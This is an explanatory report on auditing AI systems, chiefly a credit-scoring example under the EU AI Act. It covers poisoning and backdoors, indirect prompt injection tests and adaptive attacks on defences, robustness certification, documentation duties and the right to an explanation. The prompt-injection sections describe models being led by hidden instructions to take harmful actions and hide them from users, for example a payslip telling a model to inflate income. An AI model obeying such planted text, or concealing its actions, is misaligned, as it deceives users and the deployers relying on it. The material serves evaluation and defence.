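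In a poisoning attack, an attacker corrupts the data or pre-trained components that developers use to build the model. The attacker may want to worsen the model's performance generally or to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when an input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests miss backdoors because test records do not contain the trigger. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, poisoning also includes corrupting documents that a system looks up while running.

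A vendor can test for poisoning by adding known bad records to a copy of the training data, retraining the model and recording how many it takes to breach a limit. The vendor should report that number as a count as well as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the result may not hold for subtler aims. Still, a vendor cannot assume that a large dataset protects a model from a small number of bad records. A vendor that tracks where each batch of data came from can remove a bad source and retrain.

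Confidentiality attacks extract information from a system's outputs. In lending, someone might work out whether a named person was in the training data, which would reveal that the person had once borrowed. A competitor might copy the model by sending it many applications and training another model on the answers. Fraudsters could also search a copy for weaknesses without the bank noticing.

The tester can mix records that the developers used in training with an equal number of similar ones that they did not, then try to tell them apart. Guessing is right half the time. A method that is right 51% of the time overall could still be right almost every time about a few people with unusual finances, so the report should give the number of people the method identifies with very few false alarms.

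### Instructions hidden in content

A language model receives its instructions and the material it processes as a single stream of text. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the model will process. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Programmers prevented that by fixing the structure of a command before inserting the user's text. The same method is not available inside a language model, because natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data.

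*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of such attacks, a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid this in its final reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, 8,648 times in all. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants were still finding successful attacks at about the same rate when the competition closed.

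Under the threat model, attackers had the advantage of seeing the preceding conversation and knowing exactly which action to trigger, but they had only a single turn and could not respond to what the model did. Dziemian and colleagues present the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That claim seems too strong, because a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results and a better attacker might succeed more often.

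Published attack success rates for the same model can differ greatly. Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in late 2025, had the lowest rate in the competition. Anthropic also tested the model in a web browser, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the percentage measures | Result |
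|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Successful attempts among all attempts | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's browser test, with new safeguards | Successful attacks among all attacks, by an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% |

If each attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder than others. A customer therefore cannot use a single-attempt rate to work out the risk from a persistent attacker, and needs success rates for several different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents from spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic published such results.

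The setting affects an attack's success as much as the number of attempts does. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Newer models are far more resistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for the previous version to 2.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes prompt injection as the area of agent safety in which the model improved most. However, the absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3% for the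 same attacker in similar scenarios.

A bank that uses a language model to read payslips should include in its tests some payslips with hidden text that tells the model to report a higher income.

### Why attack tests overstate robustness

An attack test gives an upper bound on a system's robustness. If testers break the system in 30% of cases, its true robustness is at most 70%, and it may be lower because a better attack might succeed more often. A weak attack can therefore make a system seem more robust than it is.

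Research on image classifiers showed that a defence can withstand its developers' own attacks and still fail against better ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined. Most of the developers had already tried attacks adapted to their own defences, but had not adapted them well enough. An auditor should therefore ask who designed the attack and whether they had any reason to want it to succeed.

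Language-model research repeated the mistake of relying on fixed attacks to test defences. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports breaking all eight of the defences it examined. Nasr and colleagues then attacked twelve defences, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations, and bypassed most of them over 90% of the time. Two defences that rely on careful prompt wording let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed list, but over 95% once the attack could adapt. Human testers, recruited through a competition with more than 500 participants, succeeded in every scenario.

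Adapted attacks still succeeded more often than fixed ones in 2026, though the size of the gap varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged across defences on one small model, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and adapted ones 41.8%. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences which work on one benchmark often fail on others. A longer list of fixed attacks therefore helps only if the attacks and tasks are varied.

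Defences outside the model have held up better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups, adapting after each failure. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only set-up that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it. Such a filter suits secrets that the code can recognise, but would be much less useful for catching a subtly wrong payslip figure.

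Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a layer of fixed rules that limits which actions a model may take. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to the rules did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used one weak model and one hand-written attack, and caution that they have not tried stronger attacks.

Even a large number of failed attacks is limited evidence that a system is robust. The software developer Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 attempts failed, but points out that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed. He advises against using these systems where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. For the payslip reader, this means restricting the model to filling in one income field and checking the figure against the applicant's bank statements.

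### What certification can guarantee

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change a system's answer, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a rigorous analysis of randomised smoothing, a method that provides certificates for large image classifiers. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

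Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* the probability that the classifier gives answer A for a noisy copy of the input. Suppose an attacker changes the input by a distance *d*. The proof has to hold for every classifier with this *p*, so it is enough to check the worst one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with A on the near side and another answer on the far side.

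Along the direction of the change, the noise follows a normal distribution. Write Φ(*z*) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse. If A has probability *p*, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the original input. The attacker's change moves the input closer to the boundary by *d*, so the probability of A falls to:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

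A stays the commonest answer as long as this exceeds one half, which is true while the expression inside the outer brackets is positive. The largest safe distance, or radius, is therefore:

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius *R* is about 0.64. The system can only estimate *p* from a sample, so it must use the lower end of a confidence interval. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies in a sample give answer A, the 95% lower limit on *p* is 0.997 and the radius is only 1.37.

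The radius measures straight-line distance across all the input's values together. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows a large change to one value, but if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each value can change by less than half of one of the 256 brightness levels that a screen displays. A sticker on a road sign or a slight rotation of the picture can easily exceed this radius.

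As with other proofs of robustness, the certificate applies to one input at a time, and the answer it certifies as stable may still be wrong. The certificate does not cover poisoned data or extraction. For a loan model, a distance that combines euros, years and job categories means little, and smoothing would require the bank to add noise to every application. A proof about the fields that a broker can alter would be more useful, and is feasible for a small model such as a decision tree.

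### The cost in accuracy

More noise allows a larger radius but hides detail that the classifier needs. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered by an attack, has a similar drawback. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) measured it using small photographs in ten classes. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used the same photographs and the same limit on the attacker's changes, but added millions of computer-generated images to the training data.

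| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (2018) | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial (2018) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with generated images (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The loss in accuracy fell from about eight percentage points to two, even though the attacks on the 2023 model were stronger. That model was also much larger, so the extra data does not explain the whole improvement. Design choices also affect robustness. Tamponi and colleagues note that batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, raises accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable.

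The trade-off also appears avoidable for images, at least in theory. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, found that images of different classes in standard datasets are further apart than the attacks can move them, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, even if current training does not find it. This argument does not apply to loan applications, because people who repay and people who default can give almost identical answers.

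The loan vendor must therefore decide whether to keep the unverified question about living costs. Suppose that dropping it would raise missed defaults in an ordinary year from 900 to 960. Dropping it is then worthwhile only if brokers would otherwise use the question to get more than 60 would-be defaulters approved. Checking the answers against bank statements might avoid the loss of accuracy, but would add work to each application.

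Defences for language models can also make the models less useful. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system that controls which data may influence which actions. It completed 77% of benchmark tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended model, and no injections within its threat model succeeded.

### What a provider can claim

Each kind of evidence supports a narrow statement. The figures below are invented.

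| Evidence | Truthful claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attacks | The system blocked 98% of the attacks on a named list | It blocks 98% of attacks |
| Adapted attacks | Specialists who knew the defence, and had 20 days and ten attempts per case, succeeded in 2 of 124 cases | No attacker can do better |
| Poisoning test | Adding 100 bad records of a stated type kept both error rates within their limits | The model has no backdoor |
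| Extraction test | A named method identified 3 of 1,000 people in the training data, with one false alarm | The model reveals no personal data |
| Smoothing certificate | For 55% of test images, the answer is correct and no change smaller than 0.64 alters it, at a stated confidence level | Attackers cannot fool the system |
| Rules outside the model | The payslip reader cannot send data or approve a loan, provided the rules work as specified | The income it reports is correct |

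All these claims except the certificate go out of date quickly, because attackers improve while the system stays the same. The organisers of the prompt-injection competition plan new scenarios for each round, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) they had run it again several times by August 2026. A provider should therefore state in the instructions for use when each attack test was run and on which version of the system, and repeat the test when someone publishes a stronger attack.

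## Writing and checking documentation

The loan vendor now has test results for recessions, missing data and dishonest brokers, and has to decide who receives which results. A bank that receives 200 pages of test logs may overlook the one limit it has to respect, while an inspector needs more than the bank's short manual to check the figures in it.

### Who needs to know what

The AI Act requires separate documents for different readers. The current wording is on the European Commission's pages for *Article 11*, *Annex IV*, *Article 13*, *Article 50* and *Article 53*.

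| Reader | What they need to know | Document | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, such as the bank | What a score means, how often it is wrong and when to stop relying on it | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Customers |
| Affected people, such as loan applicants | That AI is involved, and why it led to a decision about them | Notices (Articles 26 and 50), explanations (Article 86) | The person concerned |
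| Authorities and notified bodies | How the provider built and tested the system, in enough detail to check it | Technical file (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Officials and assessors, in confidence |
| Companies that build on a general-purpose model | What the model can and cannot do | Documentation for downstream providers (Article 53) | Those companies |
| The public | What data a general-purpose model learned from | Summary of training content (Article 53) | Anyone |

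The public gets the least access to documentation. A journalist who wants the loan model's error rates has no right under these articles to see the manual or the technical file, and the summary of training data is required only for general-purpose models.

### Instructions for use and the technical file

Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the system's levels of accuracy and robustness, the hardware and maintenance it needs, its expected lifetime, foreseeable misuse that could harm people, and any changes the provider had planned at the time of the conformity assessment. A provider that intends to retrain its model every quarter would describe the retraining in the instructions.

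The manual must include performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data only "when appropriate". Annex IV lists accuracy for those groups among the contents of the technical file without that qualifier. A vendor could therefore record in the file that the model wrongly rejects 14% of applicants under 25 but leave the figure out of the manual. An auditor who has both documents should compare them and ask about any group that appears in only one.

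The technical file includes the manual and the reasoning behind it. It must record design choices, test reports, any trade-offs the provider made to meet the requirements, where the training data came from and how the provider labelled and cleaned it, a history of changes, and a plan for monitoring after sale. It must also list the harmonised standards the provider applied or, if there were none, describe in detail how the system meets the requirements. The only standard cited so far covers quality management, so a provider completing its file today has to write that description for every requirement from risk management to robustness.

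Small and medium-sized companies could already use a simplified version of the file, and the 2026 amendment extended that option to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps. Notified bodies must accept the simplified version.

### Notices about AI and AI-made content

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and it has four main duties:

- Providers of chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people must ensure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
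- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin.
- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

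These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Some providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). People must receive the notice by their first interaction or exposure.

The loan form is probably outside Article 50 because applicants do not converse with the model. The bank informs them under Article 26 instead. A chat assistant that helps them fill in the form needs an Article 50 notice.

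Two other texts help to interpret the article: the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July, and a code of practice on marking and labelling. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *EU AI Act* (2026), both rank below the Act, because the guidelines are not binding and following the voluntary code does not conclusively prove compliance.

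An auditor can check that a chatbot tells users it is an AI by opening the chat as a customer would. Marks on AI-generated content need more testing, because Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires them to be robust as far as is technically feasible. A tester could generate 200 images, crop and compress them, and count how many the detector still recognises. The article sets no minimum detection rate, so the provider has to choose one and justify it.

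### Documents for general-purpose models

The code of practice for general-purpose models includes a *Model Documentation Form* that brings the required documentation together. The form covers the model's properties, licences, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (companies that build systems on the model). Downstream providers should receive their items without asking, while the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs and give a legal basis.

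The code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, commits signatories to answer further questions from downstream providers within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. Signatories may withhold information that a downstream provider does not need, and trade secrets remain protected. They must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. If the loan vendor uses a signatory's language model to read payslips, it could ask how well the model reads photographs of creased paper.

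Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from documenting them for regulators and for downstream vendors, unless the model poses systemic risk. A vendor that chooses an open model may therefore have nobody to ask about its limits and have to find them through its own tests.

The exemption does not cover the public summary of training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers fill in a template that the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". The law firm Slaughter and May explains that providers must publish the summary on their website and on all of the model's public distribution channels by the time the model reaches the EU market. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.

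### Datasheets, cards and standards

Developers had formats for much of this information before the Act.

| Format | Subject | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Why and how someone collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, suitable uses, who maintains it |
| Model card | A trained model | Intended use, performance (ideally for each group of people) and limitations |
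| System card | A model or product together with its safeguards | Tests of capabilities and safety, known misbehaviour, protective measures |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | An AI system and its surroundings | A common list of items on the social and environmental context, the system, its models and its datasets |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, and Annex IV now uses the term. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards a year later. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes how the format became a convention on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models. A model card would not be enough for the bank, because the 20% cut-off is part of the system around the model. A system card could include the cut-off, but system cards have no fixed template, so it is hard to compare cards from different developers.

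ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), the final draft of ISO/IEC 12792, offers a shared vocabulary for such documents. It lists what to describe about a system, including uses that the provider rules out and comparisons with alternative systems, and about a dataset, including its provenance and biases. The taxonomy helps a provider notice a missing subject, but the provider could still write something vague under every heading.

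The draft European standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, is meant to add requirements and guidance to the terminology. StandICT.eu says it is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. A standard for every sector is unlikely to mention unemployment, so the loan vendor will still have to work out which conditions matter to a bank.

### Checking a document in three stages

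Article 13's adjectives suggest that the auditor should first check whether the document is complete, then whether each item is clear enough to act on, and finally whether it is correct.

To check that each required item is present, the auditor lists the items and notes where each one appears. If the provider thinks an item does not apply, the document should explain why. The auditor should also try to find the document the way its readers would. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reports that the lab had to follow several links to reach some public summaries of training data and found others by accident.

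The auditor checks whether each item is specific enough for a reader to act on. Most of the summaries that AIAL examined named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source but omitted the version. The archive's contents differ between versions, so a publisher cannot work out whether its pages were in the training data. AIAL also criticises phrases such as "may use", which leave open whether the developer filtered the data.

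The table shows how the loan vendor could improve a vague sentence in its manual. All the figures are fictional.

| Draft | What the bank still lacks |
|---|---|
| The model is highly reliable, although results may vary in difficult economic conditions. | Which results vary, in which conditions and by how much |
| The model makes more errors when unemployment is high. | A figure for unemployment and for each kind of error |
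| With unemployment at 8%, version 4.2 approved 31% of applicants who defaulted and rejected 10.8% of those who repaid. In an ordinary year, the figures are 30% and 10%. | The cut-off, the source of the figures, and what to do if unemployment goes higher |
| With unemployment at 8% and a cut-off of 20%, version 4.2 approved 31% of applicants who defaulted and rejected 10.8% of those who repaid (test report 42-7, 3 March 2026). In an ordinary year, the figures are 30% and 10%. We have not tested the model above 8%. If unemployment passes 8%, stop automatic rejections and ask our validation team for new figures. | Nothing it needs for this decision |

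The bank now knows that someone has to watch the unemployment figures, and it can plan for a recession. If 9% of its 50,000 applicants would default, it will approve 1,395 of those who would default, compared with 900 in an ordinary year. The additional 495 defaults would cost €1.98 million, at €4,000 each.

To check whether the claim is true, the auditor first traces the 31% figure to test report 42-7 and confirms that the report is dated and signed. The auditor also checks that the report covers a test of version 4.2, with a 20% cut-off, on records the developers had not used in training, and that nobody has changed the model since the test.

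Next, the auditor recalculates the figure from the test log that Annex IV requires. The log should list the model's estimate and the actual outcome for every applicant. If it shows that the model approved 558 of 1,800 defaulters, the rate is 31%, so the arithmetic is right.

The auditor then runs the released model on the same records. A typical credit-scoring model has no random element, so it should make the same decisions. Suppose that it instead approves 594 defaulters, or 33%. The auditor checks the settings in the log and finds that the testers used a cut-off of 18%, which rejects more people than the released model's. The testers did measure 31%, but on a system that the bank does not use.

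Two percentage points matter here because the vendor's specification requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be at most 35%. For the corrected result, the upper end is:

0.33 + 1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 1,800) = 0.352

Version 4.2 therefore narrowly fails. With the reported 31%, the upper end would have been 33.1% and the model would have passed.

New records from similar applicants provide a stronger check, if the auditor can get them, because the vendor could not have tuned the model to them. Some difference from the vendor's figure is normal on new records. With another 1,800 defaulters and a true rate of 31%, the two results would differ by up to three percentage points in 95% of cases (1.96 × √(2 × 0.31 × 0.69 / 1,800)), so a result of 33% would not disprove the vendor's figure. Any difference on the original records needs an explanation.

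Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the provider should record the exact prompts, settings and number of runs, and the auditor should compare average results. If re-running every test would cost too much, the auditor can re-run the tests that decided whether the system passed, plus a few chosen at random so that the provider could not predict them.

Readers without access to the model can still catch some errors. If a manual reports 96.7% accuracy on 50 cases, something is wrong, because each case counts for two percentage points.

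### What developers disclose

The best-known measure of disclosure by AI companies is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered information on the other six with some help from AI agents.

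| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored highest in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects this has.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers replaced many indicators, made several others stricter, and added companies that scored poorly. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but stopped in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into reporting.

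The index awards points for disclosing information, which is different from verifying it. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability they are meant to measure.

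Studies of Hugging Face cover far more models, most of them from small developers. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards and found that most models with substantial downloads had one, although the cards varied in how informative they were. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), in its overview of this research, reports that fewer than half of all models had a card and that developers rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites another study, of 159,000 models, which found that developers disclosed the training datasets for 14% of them and reported on bias for 18%.

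Measures of documentation completeness depend heavily on the sample. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20% covered interpretability. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to score 97,940 records and found that model-card documentation was 19.5% complete on average. Software may miss information in free text, but even a perfect completeness score would cover only the first stage of the check.

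A legal duty has increased the number of public summaries more than their quality. AIAL had found 39 summaries in August 2026, and by early December its *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80, 64 of them graded. Only 11 received better than a C+ for usefulness, most of them from smaller developers, and every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+. These grades reflect AIAL's own reading of the law, and its list of 46 models without a summary is preliminary. That list includes four IBM models, even though IBM came first in the Stanford index. A buyer should therefore check the documents for the specific model it wants to use rather than rely on the developer's general reputation.

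### Trade secrets, attackers and unread documents

Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. The Act limits this risk by giving the most sensitive material only to authorities, who must keep it confidential. The template for public summaries also requires less detail about licensed data. Much of what a deployer needs is of little use to a competitor. The loan vendor, for example, can publish its error rates without revealing how the model calculates a score. IBM's result suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay competitive, but IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value openness more than consumers do.

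With confidential disclosure, however, outsiders have to trust that the authorities read what they receive. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviews 13 organisations, warns that developers increasingly share information privately while public disclosure remains uneven.

The concern about attackers is justified for some details. A list of the answers the bank does not verify would help a dishonest loan broker, but the bank needs that list to decide what to check. The vendor can include it in the manual for customers and leave it out of public documents. Secrecy only delays brokers, who can discover the same weakness by trial and error, so the bank should use the delay to start checking the answers. The concern does not apply to the error rates in a recession, because a broker cannot exploit them.

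Another complaint is that nobody reads documentation. *What's documented in AI?* added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. This suggests that some users notice the cards, but a download does not show that anyone read the section on limitations. Intermediaries can help by reading long documents for other people. AIAL does this with its grades, and Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns AI companies' reports into trading cards that show gaps in their safety evidence. For the bank, the vendor could put the 8% unemployment limit on the first page of the manual and have the software show a warning when unemployment passes it.

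## Explaining individual decisions and testing the explanations

An applicant whom the bank rejects needs the reasons for their own result, in a form that lets them spot a mistake in their data or contest the outcome. They do not see the vendor's manual or technical file, and average error rates would not explain an individual rejection. EU law provides two rights to an explanation of the individual decision, one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and one in the AI Act, set out on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page.

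| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Whoever controls the data processing, which may be a credit bureau | The deployer, such as the bank |
| Which decisions | Those based solely on automated processing | Those based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure, even if a person decides |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
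| What they receive | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, so the GDPR comes first. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau's score counts as an automated decision when it largely guides what the lender does. The invented bank's loan officers confirm almost every rejection, so its applicants can probably rely on the GDPR. If the officers weighed each case themselves, Article 86 would apply instead.

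According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 will probably remain secondary to the GDPR right. The European consumer organisation BEUC gives it more weight in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that an explanation should let people recognise a breach of the AI Act, such as missing human oversight, and complain to an authority. BEUC also wants deployers to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse. These are proposals for guidelines, and Article 86 itself contains no deadline.

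### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In the leading case on the GDPR right, an Austrian operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The bureau told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this breached the GDPR, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the bureau had done enough.

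CK sued again. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who wanted the bureau to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, the bureau would also have had to list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. The court asked the EU's Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

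The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, recognises "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of its result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the controller cannot omit it because the model is complicated. If the credit score that the applicant, CK, received differed from the one the mobile phone operator acted on, the credit bureau has to explain the difference.

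The Court held that a complex formula alone does not meet this standard, and neither does a description of every step. The invented loan model shows why. Suppose it used only two facts, whether an applicant has missed a payment in the past year (*a* = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and whether they use most of their credit-card limit (*b*, likewise). The whole model might then be:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(2.197 − 0.681*a* − 0.382*b* − 0.088*ab*))

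This is complete and exact, but few applicants could work out from it that a lower card balance would have got them the loan. The Court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

Companies cannot avoid the duty just by invoking trade secrets. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person receives. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

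### What national courts have made of it

National courts have since focused on when the right begins. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had found that the score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments, but had not established that anyone had taken a specific decision about him. The higher court held that the possibility was not enough.

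Germany's Federal Court of Justice also makes the right depend on a decision, but makes the link between score and decision easier to prove. On 21 October 2026 it ruled on four claims against SCHUFA. Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that courts now presume a score caused a refusal if the refusal closely followed the score's transmission, so the applicant no longer needs the bank's internal records. Hubrig objects that people must be refused before they can look inside the system, which turns a right to control one's own data into a remedy for damage already done.

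SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to a court in Dresden. The reasoning behind the ruling is less favourable to it, according to Rijo (2026) in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history, and how it weighed those ratings against one another. It can't refuse just by calling the method a business secret. But the judges doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

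In LG Bayreuth (2025), a Bavarian regional court had likewise required a credit bureau to explain which data affect a score, how, and with what weight. Such rulings were not typical. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, criticised German civil courts for mostly carrying on as before after the EU judgments.

The scoring methods have also changed during the litigation. The German claims concern letters from 2023. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA introduced a reformed score on 17 March 2026. A lender therefore has to keep the means of explaining a decision for as long as someone may challenge it, even after replacing the model.

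The German rulings add to what the EU judgment requires of an explanation. An example of a change that would have led to approval may satisfy the Court of Justice, but it does not show how the model weighed the different types of data. To be safe in Germany, a bank needs to provide both the example and the weighting.

### Readable models, attributions and counterfactuals

Some models are simple enough to read directly. A scorecard adds or subtracts fixed points for each fact about an applicant, so a loan officer can redo the sum by hand. Short decision trees and lists of rules can also be followed by hand. These models suit tables with a modest number of meaningful fields, which most lending uses. They stop being readable when they have hundreds of rules, or when one of the fields is an unexplained score from a credit bureau.

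For models that people cannot interpret directly, software can estimate how much each feature contributed to a result. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one such method, LIME, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. LIME makes many altered copies of an application, obtains the model's estimate for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula approximates the model for applications similar to the original. LIME is quick and works with any model, but its results depend on how wide a neighbourhood around the original the developer chooses and on which copies the software randomly generates.

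SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), takes the difference between a model's estimate for an applicant and a baseline, and divides it among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. SHAP suits developers looking for errors and lenders that must describe how they weighed different data.

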